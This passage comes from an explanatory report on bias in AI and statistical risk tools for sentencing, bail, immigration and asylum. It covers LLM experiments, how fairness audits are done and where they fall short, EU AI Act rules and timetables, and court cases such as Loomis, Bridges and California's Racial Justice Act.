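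With 96 comparisons per model and a 10% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about 10 significant differences. When randomness was at its lowest setting, 14 of 15 models had more than chance could plausibly explain. The defendant's wealth made a significant difference in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. Women generally received shorter sentences where the defendant's sex mattered, and people registered in rural areas tended to receive longer ones where household registration mattered. Research on human courts has found both patterns.

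Newer models were no fairer, and models that predicted the real sentences more accurately were more biased, as one would expect if they had learned the habits of real judges. However, most of the models were small or medium-sized and lacked the step-by-step reasoning that is now common. Also, counting significant differences shows that bias exists but doesn't measure how many months it adds to a sentence.

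The models were poor at sentencing in general. The sentences they proposed differed from the real ones by 65 months on average, and the average percentage error was 219%. A proposal can be at most 100% too short, so some must have been far too long. Models this inaccurate would be unfit for use in court even if the gaps between groups were fixed.

*Judging by Appearances?* (2025) tested how well models that process both images and text make bail decisions. All but one were right less than half the time. The models denied bail to most of the people who should have received it, whether black or white, male or female. In about 68% of these wrongful denials, the model's reported confidence was high.

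Models can do better than judges at ignoring some irrelevant facts. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant influenced the judges but not the model, which followed precedent. The experiment did not vary race.

Models may also be more consistent than judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, and the models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. If courts used a model, a defendant's sentence would depend less on who heard the case, but the model would apply any bias just as consistently.

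### Choosing between immigrants

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as American immigration officers and choose between pairs of invented applicants 10,000 times. They randomly varied nine characteristics in the profiles, including sex, country of origin, education, job plans and previous visits.

Most differences between countries were not statistically significant. In the original experiment, human participants disfavoured applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia, but the models did not. The models favoured women. GPT-3.5 was 16.8% less likely to choose a man than an otherwise identical woman, and GPT-4 was 25.5% less likely.

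Mao and Zhao nevertheless conclude that the models are biased by nationality. They base this on interviews, in which the models ranked Germany and France above Poland and suggested extra security checks for Iraqis, Sudanese and Somalis. But the models' 10,000 choices show little direct discrimination by nationality, and these are better evidence of how the models decide than their answers to general questions about countries.

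Indirect discrimination is a more serious risk. GPT-4 overwhelmingly preferred applicants with an American job contract and rejected almost everyone who had once entered illegally. It also favoured doctors over janitors far more strongly than people did. The experiment assigned these characteristics at random, but in reality they vary by country. If 40% of applicants from one country have a job contract and 10% from another do, a model that admits only people with contracts will admit four times as large a share of applicants from the first country, without using nationality.

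### Summaries of asylum interviews

These sentencing, bail and immigration studies tested models on researchers' prompts, not in courts or immigration offices. The clearest example of official use, or at least of an official trial, is the Home Office's AI for summarising asylum interviews and, as Chiusi notes, policy information about particular countries.

The closest match to this section's topic is a task in *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), in which a model writes a one-paragraph summary of a refugee's case file for the official who will decide the claim. The files are identical except for a phrase that identifies the person as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. The paper describes its figures as placeholders, so it offers a test design but no evidence of bias yet.

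The design also needs work, because its main measure averages the size of the differences and ignores their direction. In the invented bail example, this measure would be 10%, because 50 of 500 answers changed, although the gap between the names was only 4 percentage points. A model that answered at random would look heavily biased. Mohammad and Sheikh also plan to report the direction, which would be more informative.

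Religion is a poor detail to change when testing summaries of asylum cases, because it can be the reason for the persecution. A Christian convert and a Muslim from the same country may face different dangers, and a good summary should reflect that. A better test would change something irrelevant, such as how fluently the person tells the story, and check whether the summary still contains every fact that supports the claim. The American dialect results don't establish whether fluency affects these summaries, because many asylum seekers speak through an interpreter.

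One-word answers to short prompts are also weak evidence about official decisions. An immigration officer can ask another question, request a document or approve both applicants, and has to apply legal criteria that most of these prompts leave out. Including criteria in a prompt can change a model's decisions considerably. In *FairFund-Bench*, models typically gave $165 more to people whose hardship was not their own fault than to people who had caused theirs. The difference rose to $381 when the prompt told models to consider who was most deserving.

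The Home Office could test whether summaries affect asylum decisions by giving caseworkers the full transcript in every case, adding a summary in randomly chosen cases, and comparing the results by nationality. Courts in Wisconsin and Utah used the same method to test a bail score.

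## How fairness audits are done, and what they can miss

A biased tool can pass a fairness audit if the auditor compares its scores with records that contain the same bias. Other tests can detect what this comparison misses, but they require data that agencies often lack or keep secret.

### The order of an audit

There is no single standard procedure, but a thorough audit would go roughly like this:

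1. Define the decision and the harm. The auditor finds out what happens to people with high scores and which mistakes hurt them. A wrong high score can delay a federal prisoner's release. If a probation service uses high scores to offer treatment, the people who lose out are those the tool misses.
2. Trace the data. This means finding out who recorded each input and outcome, and who is missing from the records. The auditor should also recalculate some scores by hand, which could have caught the swapped formulas in OxRec, the Dutch probation tool, years earlier.
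3. Choose the groups and outcomes before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the comparison that looks best.
4. Run several tests, because each detects different problems.
5. Examine overrides, by comparing how often officials depart from the advice for people who have the same score but belong to different groups.
6. Look for alternatives, such as a model with smaller gaps, a different threshold or a milder consequence for people with high scores.
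7. Repeat the tests regularly, as the law requires for PATTERN, the federal prison score, and whenever the tool, the policy or the population changes.

The first step matters because a tool that is acceptable in one setting may not be in another. Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, introduces three example assessments by an American task force on AI in criminal justice, including one on software that classifies state prisoners. The assessments use hypothetical cases and do not rate products, because the same technology raises different questions depending on who uses it, why, and whom it affects.

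Because of selective labels, auditors can check an override against later arrests only if the judge released the person.

### Choosing a test

Auditors compare error rates across groups to see which groups the tool is wrong about more often, and they check calibration to see whether the same score corresponds to the same likelihood of the predicted outcome in each group. Both tests need a recorded outcome for each person, so errors in the records affect both.

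The hit-rate test compares how often decisions about each group are right, for example how often border searches find contraband. A lower hit rate for one group suggests that officers search its members on weaker evidence. But when risk is distributed differently in the two groups, the test can indicate discrimination where there is none or miss discrimination that exists.

Suppose officers search every traveller with more than a 20% chance of carrying contraband. In group A, the travellers above that threshold all have a 30% chance, and in group B they all have a 60% chance. The hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband, is therefore lower for A. This looks like discrimination against A, although officers applied the same threshold to everyone. Now suppose officers lower the threshold for group B only, so that they search 200 people with a 15% chance as well as 100 with a 60%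 chance. They find contraband on 90 of these 300 people, so both groups have a hit rate of 30%. Comparing hit rates now reveals no problem, although officers are treating B more harshly.

A causal comparison tries to find out whether two people who differ only in one trait, such as ethnicity, would get different scores. With real records, researchers can only approximate this by matching or weighting, and the COMPAS estimates showed how much the results depend on which factors are controlled for. Those estimates left out criminal history. Adding it is an imperfect fix because it can hide discrimination by the police and courts that produced that history.

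In a paired-input test, the auditor runs the same file through the tool twice, changing one detail the second time. This works even if the formula is secret, as long as the auditor can run the tool. But it shows only how the tool responds to the details the auditor changes. For example, changing only a defendant's race would never alter a Public Safety Assessment score, because race is not an input, even if other inputs act as proxies for it.

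Finally, an auditor can compare the scores with an outcome that depends less on policing than arrests do. This is the most informative test for label bias and usually the hardest to carry out.

### One biased tool, several verdicts

In the example of the two neighbourhoods, 40% of released people reoffend in each, but unequal policing produces recorded rates of 20% and 30%. Suppose each has 1,000 released people in the same three age groups. A tool scores people by age and neighbourhood, matches the arrest records perfectly, and flags everyone who scores above 25%.

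| Age group | People in each neighbourhood | Actually reoffend | Score if lightly policed | Score if heavily policed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 200 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Middle | 400 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Oldest | 400 | 20% | 10% | 15% |

People in the middle age group reoffend equally often in both places. The tool flags all 400 of them in the heavily policed neighbourhood and none in the other. An auditor would get these results:

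| Test | Lightly policed | Heavily policed | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration against arrests | Every score correct | Every score correct | No bias |
| Hit rate (flagged people rearrested) | 40% | 40% | No bias |
| False positive rate against arrests | 15% | 51% | Possible bias |
| False negative rate against arrests | 60% | 20% | Possible bias |
| Causal comparison, middle age group | Score of 20% | Score of 30% | Neighbourhood raises the score |
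| Paired inputs, same person with a new address | Score of 20% | Score of 30% | Neighbourhood raises the score |
| Flagged people who actually reoffended | 80% | 53% | Bias against the heavily policed |

The tool passes the calibration and hit-rate tests perfectly because both use the skewed arrest records. The error-rate test flags a problem, but its results would be the same if the recorded rates were accurate, so an auditor cannot use it to tell biased records from a real difference in behaviour.

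The causal comparison and the paired inputs show that an address changes the score. But the developer could reply that the address predicts arrests, and neither test can show that the arrests themselves are biased.

Both tests could also miss the bias entirely if the tool used past arrests instead of neighbourhood. Changing the address would then have no effect. Matching people by their arrests would pair people whose behaviour was quite different, since three arrests correspond to about six offences in the lightly policed neighbourhood and about four in the other.

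Only the comparison with actual reoffending shows both that the tool is biased and against whom. Real auditors have to use substitutes for this information, such as anonymous surveys that ask people about their own offences, crimes that victims report, or serious violence alone, which police are less likely to overlook. All of these have weaknesses. For instance, people may lie in surveys, and an anonymous survey cannot show whether a particular person's score was right.

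For visas, exit records that cover every visitor would measure overstaying better than past refusals do, although they don't include the people whom officials refused.

If no substitute is available, the auditor can still calculate how unequal policing would have to be to explain the result, as with COMPAS and PATTERN. Here it would have to be unequal by a ratio of 1.5, and people who know the local police may be better able than a statistician to judge whether that is plausible.

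### The search for a less discriminatory model

Auditors who find a gap between groups should also check whether the agency could have avoided it. Emily Black and colleagues discuss this question in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024).

Suppose a developer trains 50 models on the same records, using different settings and combinations of variables, and several of them are right about 70% of the time. One of these has false positive rates of 30% for group A and 15% for group B, while another has rates of 24% and 18%. Choosing the second reduces the gap from 15 points to 6 without losing measured accuracy, which makes it hard to argue that good predictions required the larger gap.

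In American disparate impact cases, the person challenging a practice can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose. That is hard for an outsider who has neither the data nor the model. Black and colleagues therefore argue that the law should require developers in fields covered by civil rights law to make a reasonable search for such alternatives. This seems sensible, because developers already try out many models and could measure the gaps between groups in each one with little extra work.

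If a developer compares 50 models and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups, part of that model's advantage may be luck. Suppose all 50 have a true gap of 10 points, and the developer tests them on 700 people from each group who had no new arrest. If the models' random errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be only about 5 points. Models tested on the same people tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect, but the developer should still check the chosen model on new data.

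If arrests are biased, a search limited to the models that best predict them could also exclude one that is better at predicting crime.

Two models with the same accuracy can disagree about individuals. A defendant might go to jail because the developer chose one model over another that was equally accurate. Applying Black and colleagues' argument can make such choices less harmful to groups, but they remain somewhat arbitrary for the defendant.

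### Small samples and overlapping groups

Many audits are too small to detect the gaps they look for. If 60 people in a group were not rearrested and the tool flagged 20% of them, the 95% margin of error on that false positive rate is about 10 percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 20% and 25%, an auditor needs about 1,100 people without a new arrest in each group. An audit of a few hundred people that finds "no significant difference" may therefore have missed a substantial one. Reporting the range of gaps consistent with the data is more useful.

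Running many tests makes a false finding of bias more likely. If a tool is perfectly fair and an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will wrongly indicate bias.

Auditors who check one characteristic at a time can also miss people who belong to two groups. In this invented example, the four groups are equally large:

| False positive rate | Women | Men | Both sexes |
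|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| White | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Both groups | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A tool can treat black and white people equally on average, and women and men too, yet produce three times as many false positives for black women and white men as for white women and black men. Real gaps are rarely this symmetrical, but the British police's face recognition software made far more false matches for black women than for black men.

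Checking every combination of sex, ethnicity and age may leave too few people in each group for reliable results. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so a sample of 2,000 people has an average of 50 in each, with far fewer in the smallest minorities. An auditor can pool several years of data, or choose in advance a few combinations that there is reason to worry about.

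### Missing ethnicity data

The agency often has no data on ethnicity. It can ask people, but some will refuse, especially if they distrust the police. It can also link its files to a census or population register, or guess ethnicity from names and addresses, though guessing usually makes gaps between groups look smaller.

Suppose the true false positive rates are 30% in one ethnic group and 10% in another of the same size, and an audit guesses ethnicity wrongly for a random 20% of each. The measured rates will be 26% and 14%, so the gap will appear to be 12 points instead of 20. If the errors are not random, the measured gap can be too small or too large. For example, addresses identify ethnicity best in segregated areas, where policing may also be unusual.

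European agencies have sometimes avoided such data because data protection law gives special protection to information about ethnic origin, religion and health. The EU's AI Act originally allowed only developers of high-risk systems to use this information to look for bias. Since July 2026, an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has let agencies that use these systems do so too, along with developers and users of other AI.

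The conditions are strict. The agency must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, not pass them to others, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The deletion rule could hinder monitoring, because an agency repeating the test a year later may have to collect the data again.

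The new provision also states that it does not require agencies to look for bias. A police force that wants to avoid finding bias can choose not to collect the data, unless another law requires it to check.

### Trade secrets and the duty to check

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, the judge mentioned the rating at sentencing, and Loomis received six years in prison. He argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the developer treated its weights as a trade secret.

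In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers that went into his COMPAS risk score and that the judge had other grounds for it. But the court ruled that judges may not use COMPAS to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports containing a score must also warn judges that the weights used to calculate it are secret, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates too many minority defendants as high risk.

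Being able to check the answers is a weak safeguard, because the score can be wrong even when every answer is right. This could happen with the Dutch probation software, which gave drug misuse the wrong weight. The written warning also does little to help, since a judge who reads it learns to be careful but not how far off the score might be. Secrecy is less of an obstacle to statistical audits. ProPublica tested COMPAS without its formula by using scores and later arrests, but a single defendant in jail cannot do that.

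The English Court of Appeal took a stricter view of secrecy in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live face recognition in Cardiff. Under the Equality Act, public bodies must consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes. The force had never tried to find out whether its software was biased, and the manufacturer would not reveal details of the training data.

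The court thought the manufacturer's secrecy understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police from their own duty to find out whether the software was biased. It also held that having an officer review each match was not enough. The court ruled against the police for failing to check, without finding that the software was biased. A claimant in a similar case therefore need not prove discrimination with data that only the police or the manufacturer holds.

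The two cases do not contradict each other, because one concerns a defendant's right to a fair sentence and the other concerns the public's right to equal treatment. *Bridges* is more useful for auditing because it gives public bodies a reason not to buy software they cannot test. It does not guarantee prompt testing, as the long delay in testing Britain's police photograph database shows.

### Registers and impact assessments

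People can only demand an audit of a tool they know exists. The Netherlands has a public Algorithm Register, but the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found during its inquiry that none of the probation service's four risk assessment tools was in it. The service also hadn't carried out the required data protection impact assessments for the tools. However, it had been open about using them, and their formulas were public. Agencies also write their own register entries, as the Dutch foreign ministry did for its visa software.

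Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system and to publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system on one of four impact levels. At higher levels, the department must meet stricter requirements, such as getting outside review and having a human make the final decision. The directive covers rule-based systems and ordinary statistics as well as machine learning, so a department cannot avoid it by using a simple formula.

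The department answers the form's questions itself, though, and most of them are about procedures. A department can truthfully say it has a process for testing bias without publishing how often the tool is wrong about people of each nationality. The directive also does not bind provincial courts or local police.

The EU will have a database of high-risk AI systems, but police and migration authorities will register theirs in a section that the public cannot see. Under the 2026 amendments, however, national bodies that enforce equality law can request documents about a system from the authority that oversees compliance with the AI Act. That authority must get the documents from the developer or agency if necessary. Many of them may not exist until the rules for high-risk systems take effect.

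### The EU's timetable

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list. For law enforcement, the list includes assessing whether someone will offend or reoffend, profiling people during investigations, and evaluating evidence. For migration, it includes assessing the risk posed by people who want to enter or stay, helping to examine visa and asylum applications, and identifying people, except when checking travel documents. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible.

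These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for new or significantly redesigned police, justice and migration systems |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

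AI components of the EU's large border databases that are in service before August 2027 have a separate deadline of 31 December 2030. The 2028 date for "full effect" applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

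The exemption for older systems could discourage agencies from reducing bias in their risk scores. Between December 2027 and August 2030, an agency with an old risk score doesn't have to comply unless it significantly changes the design, in which case it has to comply at once. If retraining a model to reduce bias counts as a significant change, an agency that does so would lose the extra time.

A high-risk tool stays on the high-risk list even if a human makes the final decision, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). Officials often cite that human role when they defend a tool. A developer can claim an exemption for narrow tasks such as preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people.

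### The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited assessing a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. The European Commission's *Recital 42* gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics, and states that authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour.

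The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. If an agency relies on other information to avoid the ban, that information must play a real and substantial part in the assessment. The ban also does not cover patrol maps that do not profile individuals, predictions of administrative offences, or systems used only for national security.

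A score that predicts visa overstays would therefore be outside the ban wherever overstaying is only an administrative offence. Such a score can still use nationality, although discrimination law still applies. Reoffending tools also generally remain legal, because they use criminal records and an official makes the final judgment. Bijlsma and colleagues note that they could become illegal without that judgment. An audit of whether officials override a tool could then be important legal evidence, because if they never do, the tool's score may in effect be the final decision.

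### Whether simple formulas count as AI

The Act applies only to AI systems, and many risk scores are simple formulas. To count as an AI system under the Act, a system must infer from its input how to produce predictions or other output, but it doesn't have to keep learning after its release.

The Dutch inspectors consider OxRec an AI system because its developers derived its weights from labelled records of Swedish prisoners, which is also how supervised machine learning works. Bijlsma and colleagues find this argument plausible but not conclusive. OxRec uses a statistical method from the 1970s in which people choose the variables and how they combine, and the data determine only the weights. A neural network can find combinations that nobody specified, for example that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group.

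But complexity does not separate statistics from AI very well. Bijlsma and colleagues point out that programmers routinely call naive Bayes, a simple method common in spam filters, machine learning. They suggest dividing the two by purpose instead, because classical statistics mainly explains relationships while machine learning predicts new cases, as OxRec does. The Commission's guidance also favours a broad reading, but it isn't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice will ultimately decide.

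Bijlsma and colleagues do not choose between a broad and a narrow reading of the Act. A broad reading could cover everyday formulas used in schools, banks and hospitals, which lawmakers probably did not intend. A narrow reading would exempt scores that can affect a person's liberty, even though the Act lists that use as high-risk.

The broad reading seems more convincing for criminal justice. Nearly all tools used to predict reoffending are simple formulas, so under a narrow reading, their entry on the high-risk list would cover almost nothing. The worry about schools and hospitals is also less serious than it sounds, because the strictest rules apply only to listed uses.

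Even a broad reading of the legal definition of AI leaves an exception for rules that people write themselves. The inspectors decided that three tools for assessing sex offenders were not AI because humans had devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt this, because the tools also draw on statistical research and the exception seems meant for tasks like sorting a database. But the exception could well cover a list of suspect nationalities like the one in Britain's former visa tool, or scoring rules like those of the American detention tool, and officials can do a great deal of harm with such software.

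### Statistical claims in California

An audit helps a defendant only if a court will accept its results. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court required proof of intentional discrimination in the defendant's own case, so statistics about other cases were not enough. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 removes that requirement for charges and sentences in the state, whether or not officials used a risk score.

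*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes two ways defendants can use statistics to make a claim under the Act. They can show that prosecutors sought more severe charges against them than in similar cases in the same county, or that the court imposed a more severe sentence. They must first present facts indicating a substantial likelihood of a violation. They can then ask prosecutors for data, and the court decides the claim at a hearing. A later law extended the Act to people already convicted.

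Komarla cites a state committee that found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on the merits of a statistical claim after a hearing. The courts rejected two of the claims because they did not accept the expert's method and wanted examples of people who had faced different charges for similar conduct.

Deciding which cases are similar is the same problem as choosing controls in a causal comparison. A prosecutor will want to compare people with the same record, while the defence may argue that past discrimination produced the record. Courts also have to decide how large a gap must be to matter, and whether a small, precisely measured gap counts for more than a large, uncertain one.

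Komarla founded Redo.io, a free platform that lets lawyers make such comparisons using 95,000 California prison records. The records omit people who received no prison sentence, which could hide discrimination. If prosecutors offer white defendants probation more readily, the white people left in the data will tend to have more serious cases, and their sentences may look no shorter than those of black people.

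Ordinary code does the calculations, and a language model then writes a report on the results. The report can be misleading even when the numbers are right. Suppose 60 of 100 black defendants and 40 of 100 white defendants receive a sentence enhancement. The risk for black defendants is 1.5 times as high, but the odds ratio is 2.25. A lawyer who told a court that black defendants were "2.25 times as likely" to get the enhancement would be wrong.

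Komarla tested GPT-5-mini, a small model, on 30 such reports. People with some training in statistics scored the reports 0.76 out of 1 on average, and GPT-5-mini, grading its own work, scored them 0.71. The reports explained p-values well but were weak on sample size, which people scored at about 0.6 and the model at about 0.5. They often stated how many people were in each group without explaining what a small number meant for the result.

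That weakness could mislead a court. In one comparison of Mexican and white prisoners, the odds ratio for a property crime outcome was 1.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 4.55. The data were therefore also compatible with no disparity, or with one in the opposite direction, although the ratio sounds like strong evidence on its own.

The reports received a perfect score for attributing disparities to systemic factors and not to any group's inherent criminality, but the prompt had told the model to do this, so the score mostly measures whether the model followed instructions. The prompt was right to rule out claims about inherent criminality, which sentencing data could never support. But a disparity can also come from chance or from differences between the cases, so always attributing it to systemic factors means assuming part of what the defendant has to prove.
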